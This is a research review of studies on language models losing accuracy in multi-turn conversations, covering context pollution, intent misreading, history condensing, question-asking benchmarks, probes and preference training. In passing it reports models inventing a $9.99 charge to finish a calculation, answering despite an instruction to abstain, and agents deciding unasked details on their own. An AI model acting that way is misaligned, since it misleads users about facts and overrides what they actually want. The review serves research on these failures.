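| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 / 60.8 / 64.9 | 14.0 / 19.0 / 20.5 | 58.5 / 62.0 / 64.0 |

RLSTA improved every score, including those for code, which its training didn't cover. But ordinary GRPO, which rewards only a right final answer, achieved 60–88% of the average gain, so most of the improvement apparently comes from rewarding right answers in long conversations. The anchor added least where the user corrected values, between −1.4 and +2.0 points. This fits the theory poorly, because a correction is the clearest case in which a model has to give up its earlier reasoning.

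Training the models to imitate correct answers worked less well. The researchers also placed the model's correct answer to the complete instruction after the bad conversation and trained the model on this combination, either directly or with DPO. On corrected values, direct training lowered the scores of three of the four models, and DPO lowered the scores of all four.

The trained models' behavior is better support for the theory. After RLSTA, final answers stayed close to the previous reply in conversations that had been going well and moved away from it in conversations that had been going badly. The models didn't learn to ignore the conversation altogether, since three of the four improved at summarizing documents that arrive over many turns and the fourth stayed about the same. A version of RLSTA that used only the anchor did about as well as the full method, so it might also work on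 tasks that no program can check.

In a more realistic test, where GPT-4o-mini chose what to reveal next, RLSTA raised Llama-3.1-8B's math score from 44% to 65%, still below the 75% that the trained model scored with complete instructions. On math, the trained model used 17% more tokens than before training; on code, it used 6% fewer. Better recovery therefore did not consistently make replies shorter. RLSTA also depends on a model that can solve the complete problem and a user who eventually supplies every detail.

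### Earlier replies in real conversations

Real users change the subject, ask for revisions and start over. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations of 5–10 exchanges from two public collections of chat logs to test how much of the history four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, needed to answer well. GPT-5 compared the replies each model wrote from partial history with those it wrote from the full history.

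GPT-5 also sorted the user messages after the first. It labelled 36.4% as standalone, such as a new question about Python in the middle of a chat. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java", and the remaining 33.1% referred to earlier replies without detail, such as "Reflect on your response". A model often needs its earlier reply to answer this last kind, seldom needs it for concrete feedback, and never needs it for a standalone message.

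The best of the shortened histories kept the user's messages and replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. With this history, the quality of new replies was about as good as with the full history, or better, for three of the four models, and replies stayed on topic about as well or better for all four. New replies were about 25% shorter at the median. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse.

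One conversation shows how an earlier reply can lengthen a later one. A user asked why RMSProp, an algorithm for training neural networks, divides by a certain quantity, and then asked whether this would slow the network down when it was far from the solution. Given the full history, the model wrote 11,153 characters that mostly answered the earlier question again, whereas given summaries it wrote 3,754 characters and addressed the new question. For the three open models, GPT-5 judged the written-out reasoning together with the visible reply. If the length figures also include that reasoning, the visible replies may have shrunk by a different amount.

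Earlier replies can also lead a model to make mistakes in a new task. A user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for showing data with many dimensions in two. The model chose the Jaccard metric, a distance measure suited to yes-or-no data. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", meaning t-SNE, another method for the same purpose. With its UMAP code in the context, GPT-5.2 kept the Jaccard setting in the t-SNE code, which Huang and colleagues classify as a bug. Without the earlier replies, it wrote t-SNE code with standard settings. In another conversation, Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, though neither has one. When later asked for an abstract of an essay that mentioned neither book, it used them again.

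Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 to detect it, they found it in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns and in 39% of conversations. To test whether the old replies were responsible, rather than the amount of text, they replaced those replies with random Wikipedia passages of the same length in 96 of these cases. The pollution disappeared in all 96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they define pollution as an error carried over from an earlier reply, and the passages contained nothing relevant to carry over. The test doesn't show that the model's new replies were good.

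The comparison with summaries is limited in a different way, because the old replies came from the logs and were written by other models. The result shows that models can do without most of the earlier assistant text, but not that they stick to their own reasoning in particular. In a separate run where the earlier replies were each model's own, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping everything. On the sharded math problems, removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

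### Misreading the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, trace the failure to an earlier step, when the model infers what the user wants. They see early guessing as a rational response to training, which rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies. A model given an incomplete request therefore infers what a typical user would probably mean and answers that. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation by training a model, but it is consistent with how preference training and GRPO reward finished answers.

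This causes problems when the user isn't typical. In the benchmark, the simulated user rarely objects to a wrong guess and just adds the next detail. According to Liu and colleagues, models often take this detail as confirmation of what they assumed. In the bedroom example, "Only the wall behind the bed" corrects the number of walls, but a model could take the user's silence about the ceiling as agreement to paint it.

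They split the problem into two parts with a formula:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

*C* is the conversation so far, *R* is a reply, and *I* is one possible intention of the user. *P*(*I* | *C*) is how likely the model is to settle on that intention, and *P*(*R* | *I*) is how likely it is to give that reply given that intention. Suppose the model is as likely to think the user wants just one wall as one wall plus the ceiling, and calculates correctly 95% of the time. Its chance of giving the right answer is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Perfect arithmetic would raise that to only 50%, while always identifying what the user wants would raise it to 95%.

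The formula assumes that the conversation affects the reply only through the intention, which rules out contextual inertia. A model with inertia could correctly infer that the user wants one wall and still copy the ceiling from its earlier calculation. The formula is useful for describing misreading, but it can't show that misreading is the cause.

To correct how the assistant reads the conversation, Liu and colleagues put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice, a form of consolidation, and the assistant answers that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same problems. For the comparison, the researchers used five problems from each task, which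 they removed from the test.

They tested three models on the four right-or-wrong tasks from the original benchmark. They left out captions and summaries, and put the pieces in a logical order instead of a random one.

| Model | Complete instruction | One piece per turn | With mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.05 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
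| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7 on complete instructions, but its four task scores (83.2, 96.3, 90.2 and 94.5) average 91.05, so this report uses 91.05. The mediator restored about 24 points for GPT-5.2. The largest gain was in tool calls, where the score rose from 35.6 to 76.2.

It's less clear why the mediator works. One example rule tells it to take values only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. The mediator therefore clarifies the request and removes the old replies at the same time, so both explanations predict an improvement. A test could separate them by giving the assistant the rewritten request but leaving the old replies in the context.

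One comparison by Liu and colleagues supports their explanation. On GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the average only from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5. They conclude that remembering the facts isn't enough, because the model also has to work out how the user wants to apply them. But Laban and Hayashi's recap, which only listed again what the user had said, raised the same model's score by 16 points. The set-ups differ, so this gain can't be compared exactly with the mediator's 20 points, but a faithful list of what the user said seems to achieve a good part of the effect without any interpretation. The summary and Mem0 may have helped so little because they lost or scattered details.

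The experiment also provides little evidence about differences between users. Liu and colleagues present the rules as a profile of one person's habits of expression, but the benchmark has a single simulated user with a fairly uniform style, so the rules may just describe how to reassemble a sharded instruction.

### Whether larger models can avoid the loss

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because they can't recover a detail that the user left out of the conversation. On this view, a larger model only gets better at predicting what the average user wants, and so becomes more confident in the wrong answer. As evidence, Liu and colleagues reanalyze Laban and Hayashi's results and find that performance degrades by about 60% regardless of model size.

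That figure appears to be the share of the score that models kept. Laban and Hayashi's average loss was 39%, which leaves 61%, and Liu and colleagues themselves put the loss at about 30% in their introduction. Weak and strong models did keep similar shares in the original experiment, so Liu and colleagues' observation still holds, but the loss was much smaller than that figure.

The argument about missing information is right for the first turn. No model, however large, can work out from "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" that the user means one wall. But by the last turn of a sharded conversation nothing is missing, since the mediator can write a complete request from the same conversation that the assistant failed on. The mediator's rules explain how to read such a conversation, but a fact like Jay's snowballs melting has to come from the conversation itself. Liu and colleagues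 concede that the model usually has the raw facts. If one language model can extract the request with the help of a prompt, another could in principle learn to do it without one, and RLSTA partly achieved this with models of 3–8 billion parameters.

A study of retrieval systems also suggests that missing information isn't the main obstacle. Handa and Azad compared conversations that gave the complete question with conversations that gave the same question in pieces, using only pairs in which the search found every document needed for the answer both times. Answer quality was still 11.6 points lower when the question came in pieces (62.1 compared with 73.7). The selected pairs were only 24% of those available and mostly involved easier questions, because searches for questions that combine three or four facts seldom find everything.

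In principle, then, a better model could recover. Whether stronger models do so in practice is less certain. In Liu and colleagues' own results, GPT-5.2 kept only 53% of its score, compared with 62% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, and it ended up with a lower score in absolute terms. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions and follow-ups, found something similar. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 stayed ahead but lost about half its lead. (Follow-up questions may simply be harder, which would lower scores even if the conversation did no harm.)

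Handa and Azad's results suggest otherwise. When the search had found every document, the four smallest of their ten models lost 17–19 points and the other six lost 4–12. Gemma 4 31B lost the least. Over all conversations, its good runs improved by about 3 points while its bad runs got worse, so its average held but it became less reliable. Size doesn't explain Gemma's small loss, since Llama 3.3 70B has more than twice as many parameters and lost 5.4 points. The results don't indicate a fixed limit, but they give little reason to expect scale alone to remove the problem.

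### Condensing the conversation

If consolidation helps, a chat system could do it without waiting for the user to ask. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company Oracle that does this in the background. After every four exchanges, a language model condenses them into one, which replaces the originals from the turn after next, so the system first has an effect at the sixth turn. The condensing model's prompt includes worked examples of what to keep word for word, what to merge and what to leave out.

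The system does not condense the history if the assistant's replies share many new words with one another and the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens, because details that keep coming up are probably important. Without this rule, the score for table captions fell from 0.18 to 0.09 and the score for summaries from 0.13 to 0.08.

The main benefit was a shorter history, with up to 72% fewer tokens in ten-turn conversations. Accuracy changed less. With Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on tool calls, from 74.7% to 77.3% on code and from 83.5% to 84.8% on math, but fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of recalling earlier content. Across all ten datasets, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.118). Accuracy on database queries also rose by 2.5 points, even though the average history shrank by just one token, so changes of that size could easily be chance. In longer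 conversations, all 13 models that Singh and colleagues tested did better with condensing, and GPT-5 gained 3.3%.

These gains are much smaller than the mediator's, but the systems do different jobs. The mediator rewrites everything into one request before the assistant answers. MT-OSC keeps the most recent exchanges as they are, so a wrong guess can stay in the context for several turns.

When Singh and colleagues replaced their worked examples with an ordinary request for a summary, scores dropped because the summaries often left out the user's instructions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a plain summary barely helped. Huang and colleagues got good results with one-sentence summaries, but they summarized only the assistant's replies and kept every user message in full. It therefore seems safer to condense the model's replies than the user's messages.

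Choosing which replies to drop is harder. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a model needs its earlier replies, but it predicted poorly. Combined with a penalty for long histories, it preserved over 99% of the full history's performance but used only 13% fewer tokens. Li and colleagues found that a reply's position is also a poor guide to whether it is useful, so a rule such as "delete everything but the last reply" will sometimes delete useful work.

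In retrieval systems, the search engine also has to interpret the consolidated request correctly. When the search query was only the latest message, Handa and Azad's recap recovered 92–123% of the loss for the three methods that pick out names or keywords first, but only 7–39% for the other four. Recovery can exceed 100% because the recap gives the model an extra attempt and only the best attempt counts.

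Old replies don't always prevent recovery, since the recap left all the earlier replies in the context and three of the methods still recovered nearly everything. The questions had short factual answers, so a wrong early guess was typically a name or a date, which a model can replace more easily than a faulty program or a long calculation.

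## Whether models know what information is missing

A mediator or a condensed history can only rearrange what the user has already said. In the bedroom conversation, the assistant could have asked a question before calculating anything. To do that well, a model has to notice that something is missing, judge how much, ask for the right details and use the reply. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, it might ask for the room's measurements and never find out that the user wants to paint only one wall.

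*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* measures these abilities separately with MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In this benchmark the model gets only the details it asks for, whereas the simulated user in the sharded experiment eventually volunteered every detail.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Suppose a model has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim. It could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. The three answers together always identify the animal, but any two may not be enough, so the three traits form a minimal sufficient set. The size of that set, *k*, is the number of facts the model may need to be sure of the answer, which is 3 in this example.

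More formally, a set of unknown facts *S* is sufficient if, for every combination of values *s* that those facts could have,

$$\mathrm{Known}(Y \mid A \wedge S = s)$$

*Y* is the answer, *A* is what the model already knows, and "Known" means that every remaining possibility gives the same answer. The set of facts is minimal if no smaller set is enough.

Because *k* covers the worst case, a lucky question can end the search sooner. If the animal has gills, it must be the shark. The researchers write that the penguin takes all three questions, but a yes to feathers already rules out the other three animals. The turtle is a better example of an animal that takes all three, because any two answers leave another animal possible. An animal with neither gills nor feathers could be a dolphin, one that lays eggs and has no gills could be a penguin, and one that lays eggs and has no feathers could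 be a shark, since some sharks lay eggs.

A model can also get the right answer by guessing. On MediQ, an older medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters usually chose the right option in 61–74% of cases when given only the incomplete opening information. Outside mathematics, MT-InfoSeek therefore pairs the same opening facts with different hidden answers, so the most likely guess can't always be right. Its main measure, final sufficiency, is whether the facts the model has gathered by the end determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives.

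### Noticing a gap and judging its size

The logic problems give rules about a person called Alice, such as that she is smart if she is plain and proud, and ask whether she has some attribute. The researchers asked models how many more facts they would need, with choices from 0 to 4 or "not sure". Models replied that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time, but they were much worse at judging how much was missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, there were two wrong choices below the right number and two above it, but models on average guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

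The 0.6% is weak evidence that models reliably notice missing information, because the question told them to look for a gap and every problem had one. A model that always reported a gap would have had a perfect score. In the interactive part of the benchmark, the instructions even state that the opening facts are insufficient. Without that reminder, final sufficiency fell by 14 points each for Qwen3-4B on logic and Qwen3-30B on biology, but hardly changed for GPT-5-mini.

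AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, usually get no such warning, and they often don't ask for missing information. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave agents partial or contradictory task descriptions and let them ask questions. In one simulated environment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 tasks that it had completed with the full description, and it asked no questions in 59 of them. In one *EA-Bench* (2026) task, the agent shops for a camping trip, and the right order depends on whether to count supplies that someone else has promised. GPT-5.5 decided on its own not to count them, ordered four camping pads and failed, though it passed the same task when it had full information.

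*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked one in more than 5%.

### Asking for the right facts

MT-InfoSeek builds on *QuestBench* (2025), in which each problem is missing exactly one fact and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview picked correctly for 98% of problems written as equations and 91% of math word problems, but only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems.

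When several facts are missing, models do much worse. In one MT-InfoSeek test, they had to name a whole minimal sufficient set for a logic problem at once. No model got more than 40% right with two missing facts or more than 20% with three. Telling them *k* helped only modestly. Qwen3.5-27B named the correct pair in 6% of problems, or 20.5% when it knew that it needed exactly two facts. It solved all of these problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so reasoning from the facts wasn't the obstacle. (Most logic problems have several minimal sufficient sets. The researchers chose one and barred questions about the alternatives, which makes the task somewhat artificial.)

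In the interactive test, the model asks one question per turn and decides when to answer, with a limit of ten turns. The table shows how often, in percent, selected models had gathered enough information by the end on the logic problems and one of the biology tasks. In that biology task, the model predicts which stable state a gene network will reach and can ask whether a particular gene starts out active.

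| Model | Logic, *k* = 1 | Logic, *k* = 2 | Logic, *k* = 3 | Questions at *k* = 3 | Genes, *k* = 1 | Genes, *k* = 4 | Questions at *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 4.7 | 95.6 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 38.8 | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 97.8 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 5.1 | 72.9 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 3.2 | 99.2 | 90.6 | 4.0 |
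| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 60.3 | 40.5 | 2.8 | 72.9 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0 | 49.0 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 62.9 | 20.0 | 2.6 |

Every model did worse as more facts were missing, and some stopped asking far too soon. Gemini 3 Flash asked an average of 1.2 questions on gene network problems that could require four facts, and it got enough information in only 11% of cases. The ranking depends heavily on the subject, so a single score for the ability to ask questions would hide these differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the weakest models on logic and the best on genes. GPT-5-mini gathered everything it needed on all the harder mathematics problems, even with four facts missing.

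The models that did well on logic often asked more questions than they needed to. With three facts missing, GPT-5 kept asking after it had enough information in 81.5% of conversations. Across models, the correlation between the number of questions and final sufficiency rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. So GPT-5 compensates for its poor estimates of *k* by persisting. The benchmark doesn't penalize extra questions, but a real user might lose patience. Persistence also helped models recover from a useless first question. When the second question was useful, 12 of 14 models ended up within 5 points of the sufficiency they reached after a useful first question.

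Scoring only final answers would have hidden much of this. In another gene task, the model has to say whether a particular gene ends up active. With four facts missing, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time but had enough information only 51.5% of the time. At least 27% of its conversations therefore ended with a premature answer that happened to be correct.

### Rejecting early answers

To see whether models could do better if they kept going, the researchers ran the logic problems with three missing facts again and rejected any answer that came before the third question. The model could ask about whatever it liked and was free to answer after that, whether or not it had enough. Over 400 conversations per model, final sufficiency changed as follows:

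| Model | Free to answer | Early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B (high effort) | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% |

Only the two Qwen models' gains were statistically significant. The researchers see these gains as evidence of a latent ability, since the models could find useful questions they hadn't asked on their own. That is plausible, although a few extra random questions would also turn up some of the missing facts. Even when early answers were rejected, Qwen3-30B still lacked the necessary facts in almost half of its conversations.

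Holding back answers did not reliably help in the sharded conversations of *Found in Conversation*. One likely reason the results differ from MT-InfoSeek's is that the sharded user supplies the next detail even if the model has already answered, so a model that waits learns nothing extra by the end. In MT-InfoSeek, a model that stops early never gets the remaining facts. MT-InfoSeek also measured only the facts that models gathered, not how much their final answers improved.

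### The order of clinical questions

For the medical problems, the researchers turned 59 diagnostic procedures from textbooks and guidelines into decision trees. In the tree for pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. The researchers withheld the last *k* findings on a path through the tree and added irrelevant questions to the list the model could choose from.

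When three findings were missing and GPT-5-mini asked for all of them, it chose the right recommendation in 82% of conversations if it asked in the right order and 62% if it asked in the wrong order. When it missed at least one, the figures were 53% and 26%, respectively. The researchers conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when the model ends up with every fact.

The findings are the same in either order, though, so the order itself may not cause the errors. A model that doesn't know the procedure is likely both to ask out of order and to misinterpret what it learns. A second test supports this. When the researchers put all 59 decision trees in the prompt, GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy rose from 56% to 88%. After that change, once it had all three findings, it was right in 98% of conversations where it asked in the right order and 93% where it asked in the wrong order,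 although there were only 15 wrong-order conversations.

### Signals of missing information inside the model

A model that answers too early may still carry some internal sign that the question is incomplete. Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, here the probability that the question can't be answered. Researchers fit the probe's weights on labelled examples without changing the model.

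Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on math problems with missing or faulty conditions. By the end of the models' reasoning, most of the probes trained on their internal activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy. Yet the models often answered the unanswerable problems, even though the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Abstention rates on these problems ranged from 17%, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to 54%, for Qwen3-14B. In one case, a model made up a $9.99 handling charge to finish a calculation.

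The researchers then used the probe to interrupt the reasoning and encourage the model to abstain, which raised these rates to 61% and 78%. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no gain from the method on Qwen3-4B, whose abstention accuracy was 79.2% with it and 79.4% without it. That model already abstained fairly reliably when prompted, so it had less room to improve.

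A successful probe shows that a model "knows" something is missing only in the sense that a classifier can extract this information from the model's hidden states. The model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something specific to one set of problems. To test this, Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and applied them unchanged to another, using six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

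Probes carried over well between questions with the same kind of gap. They scored 0.77–0.97 from one set of math problems with missing information to another, and 0.77–0.90 between two sets of questions about passages that lacked the answer. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, scored close to chance on one of the math sets. Models might represent the two kinds of question differently, but the result changed with the layer and with controls for wording, and Kamiński and colleagues leave this possibility open.

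Probes trained on single questions did much worse on conversations. They classified a conversation as complete too early in 74–98% of cases, on average by one to two turns. At the layers where they had worked best on single questions, they scored at or below chance for three of the four models tested.

Probes trained on conversations did better, with an AUROC of about 0.93, but this figure overstates how well they detect missing information. Later turns are more likely to be complete, so a probe can score well by detecting how far the conversation has gone. When the researchers compared only states at the same turn, the average fell to about 0.8, and a classifier using only the user's words did just as well. The hidden states therefore contain the information, but reading them offered no advantage over reading the user's messages.

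### A gate that makes the model ask

Kamiński and colleagues then used a probe trained on conversations as a gate that controls when a model asks a question. Before each reply, the probe estimates the probability that the conversation is still underspecified. If the probability is at least 50%, the gate adds an instruction to ask one question about the most important missing detail. A simulated user replies by quoting whichever unrevealed fact answers the question, or says that there are no further details.

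In one conversation with Qwen3.5-9B, the user, Maria, has baked 6 trays of 12 muffins and will give away a quarter and sell the rest for $2 each. She first mentions only the 6 trays. The probe estimates a 99.5% probability that information is missing, so the model asks how many muffins are on a tray. After she replies, the probability falls to 79%, and the model asks for the price. Once she gives it, the probability falls to 35% and the gate lets the model answer, although Maria hasn't yet mentioned the muffins she is giving away. The model multiplies 72 muffins by $2 to get $144. When she adds the missing detail, it corrects the answer to 54 × $2 = $108.

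The gate chose its moments fairly well. When it made a model ask, something really was missing 74–88% of the time, compared with 54–58% for a gate that fired at random equally often. It caught 68–90% of the underspecified turns. The rate of premature answers fell from 94% to 23% for Gemma and from 92% to 69% for Ministral. But the final answers did not improve consistently, as this table of the percentage of conversations that ended correctly shows:

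| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Gate with the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Gate that asks until no facts are left | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| Prompted consolidation | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

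The probe gate scored about 8 points higher than ordinary generation for Granite and Gemma, 7 points lower for Qwen, and made no reliable difference for Ministral. Consolidation, here a recap of the user's messages before the final answer, scored 14 points higher than ordinary generation for Qwen and Granite. On single questions, the gate did better than ordinary generation, but a one-line instruction to abstain did better than the gate.

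Better detection would not have raised scores much. A gate that used the true labels for whether information was missing scored at most 8 points higher than the probe gate. One reason is that the remaining premature answers did little harm. Gated conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, within 4 points for every model, because the models usually corrected themselves, as in the muffin example.

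This seems to contradict Laban and Hayashi, who found much lower scores when models attempted an answer early. The muffin conversation and the others like it have only three to five scripted turns, so a wrong answer has fewer turns in which to affect the conversation. Both results also rely on differences that arose naturally between conversations, so neither settles how much harm an early answer does.

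The gate that continued questioning until the user had no more facts to give scored 4 to 10 points higher than the gate that used the true labels. No real system could use it, because it has to be given the number of facts in advance. The extra facts are redundant in theory, but they may help by confirming what the model would otherwise have to assume. Another possibility is that the researchers removed too many facts from some of the sufficient sets when they corrected the labels.

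Some of Gemma's low score may come from replies that were cut off before they got to the answer. The researchers limited every reply to 384 tokens, and in their earlier ungated runs Gemma reached that limit in 63% of its replies and Qwen in 17%.

### Using the reply

Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how models use a clarification once they have it. Even with perfect timing, Qwen did worse than it did with ordinary generation. But poor questions probably contributed too, since the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining facts could answer in 62–77% of the conversations with the probe gate.

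Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, reach a similar conclusion using questions about company accounts. A user might ask for net sales in a category when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never asked which year the user meant. After fine-tuning on example conversations, they asked for clarification on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns. When they did ask, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time.

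Those figures overstate how hard it is for models to use a reply. The simulated user answered "irrelevant" if the model asked the wrong question, so some of the failures came from asking the wrong question. The trained models were also right only 38% and 36% of the time when nothing was missing, and their accuracy on ambiguous questions was about 10 and 18 points lower.

The clearest evidence that using information is a separate skill comes from MT-InfoSeek's version of Twenty Questions, in which a model has to identify a hidden object. When several models received the same finished list of questions and answers, the stronger ones identified the object more reliably.

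The two main studies still differ on which weakness matters more. In MT-InfoSeek's logic problems, models that received all the facts at once nearly always answered correctly, so the main problem was failing to collect them. In the gate experiment, collecting facts at the right moment often wasn't enough. The form of the conversations may explain the difference. In the logic test, a model writes only one short question per turn, so its context never fills up with earlier guesses. With the gate, models still write full replies on some turns, as in a sharded conversation. Model size may also matter, since all four models in the gate experiment were small.

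Agents plan much worse when they have to ask for missing information. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measured how far agents' first plans fell short. This loss was 0.03–0.26, depending on the model, when the agents had every hidden fact from the start, and 0.60–0.98 when they had to ask. For every model, the hidden information accounted for more of the loss than modelling and solving the problem did. The comparison doesn't separate facts that an agent never asked for from facts that it received and then used badly.

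A user's reply can also mislead the agent. In *PersonaCUABench*, when agents looking for information asked about a requirement that the user had left out, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases. This was partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers to agents' questions conflicted with the task. For example, one agent sensibly asked which year a request referred to, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The website had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time.

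## CollabLLM and the effect of rating one reply at a time

Some models asked useful questions after researchers rejected their early answers, so an inability to ask doesn't fully explain why models guess. Preference training may teach them to guess, because raters typically choose between replies without seeing what happens next. Raters may therefore prefer a guess, which immediately looks like an answer, to a question, which helps only after the user replies.

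### Two kinds of user

Suppose half the people who ask "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" want to paint the whole room and the other half want to paint one wall. The model can give the figure for the whole room or ask which they mean. A rater who sees only this first reply can't tell which the user wants. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing the whole room scores 0.5 on average. Asking scores 0 because it gives no answer, so the rater picks the guess.

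The finished conversation gives a different result. Suppose a short question costs the user 0.1 in time and effort, and the model then always answers correctly. Asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After a wrong guess, the user has to read a long reply and write a correction, which costs 0.2, and the model recovers only 60% of the time. Guessing is therefore worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.7$$

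Asking is now ahead by 0.2, although the rater of the single reply put it behind by 0.5.

With other numbers, guessing is better than asking. If a correction lowers the score by only 0.1 and always works, guessing has an average score of 0.95, because only half the users need a second turn. If 95% of users want the whole room, the average is 0.97 even with the original penalties. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates how much the answer to a question would improve the result. They also found that asking is not always efficient when users can easily correct a mistake. The value of a question therefore depends partly on how well models recover from a wrong guess.

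### Early evidence about the cause

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 link models' lack of questions to preference training. Shaikh and colleagues measured a change during training, while Herlihy and colleagues only inferred a cause. Zhang, Knox and Choi speculated about the cause in existing models, but then measured what happens when ratings take the next turn into account.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, argued that raters who judge single replies may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question, even if the answer is wrong or wordy. They based this on the training objective and did not train a model to test it. In a sample of 600 requests from a public collection, a classifier labeled more than 23% as missing an important detail. One example is a request for places to park near 72nd Street. They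 found that GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly.

In simulated film recommendations, GPT-4 made better suggestions for very vague requests when it asked a few questions first. Its direct answers to the vaguest requests were also longer than any other kind of reply, because it added explanations and extra suggestions. So the premature answers tended to be overlong too. But the test favored asking, because each conversation ended as soon as the model recommended something, so the user couldn't correct a wrong guess.

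In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in conversations about emotional support, teaching and persuasion. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I understand". The models' replies were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these than people's replies at the same point in the same conversation.

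To find out why, the researchers trained the open model Mistral 7B on example replies and then with DPO, and tested ten saved versions from each stage. Training on example replies had no clear effect. During DPO, the model's agreement with people about when to use each of the three acts fell steadily, with correlations with training progress between −0.70 and −0.89.

The measured effect of training concerns timing more than frequency. The DPO model asked clarifying questions in 0.93% of its replies and the model trained only on examples in 0.47%, a difference within the margin of error. People asked them in about 3% of their replies. In a separate set of models that had learned from human preferences, the three acts became about 12% rarer after DPO.

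The Mistral preference data may explain part of this. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues' experiment shows that training on such preferences can make a model worse at choosing when to ask. They did not compare ratings of single replies with ratings of whole conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters would have chosen differently if they had seen the next turn.

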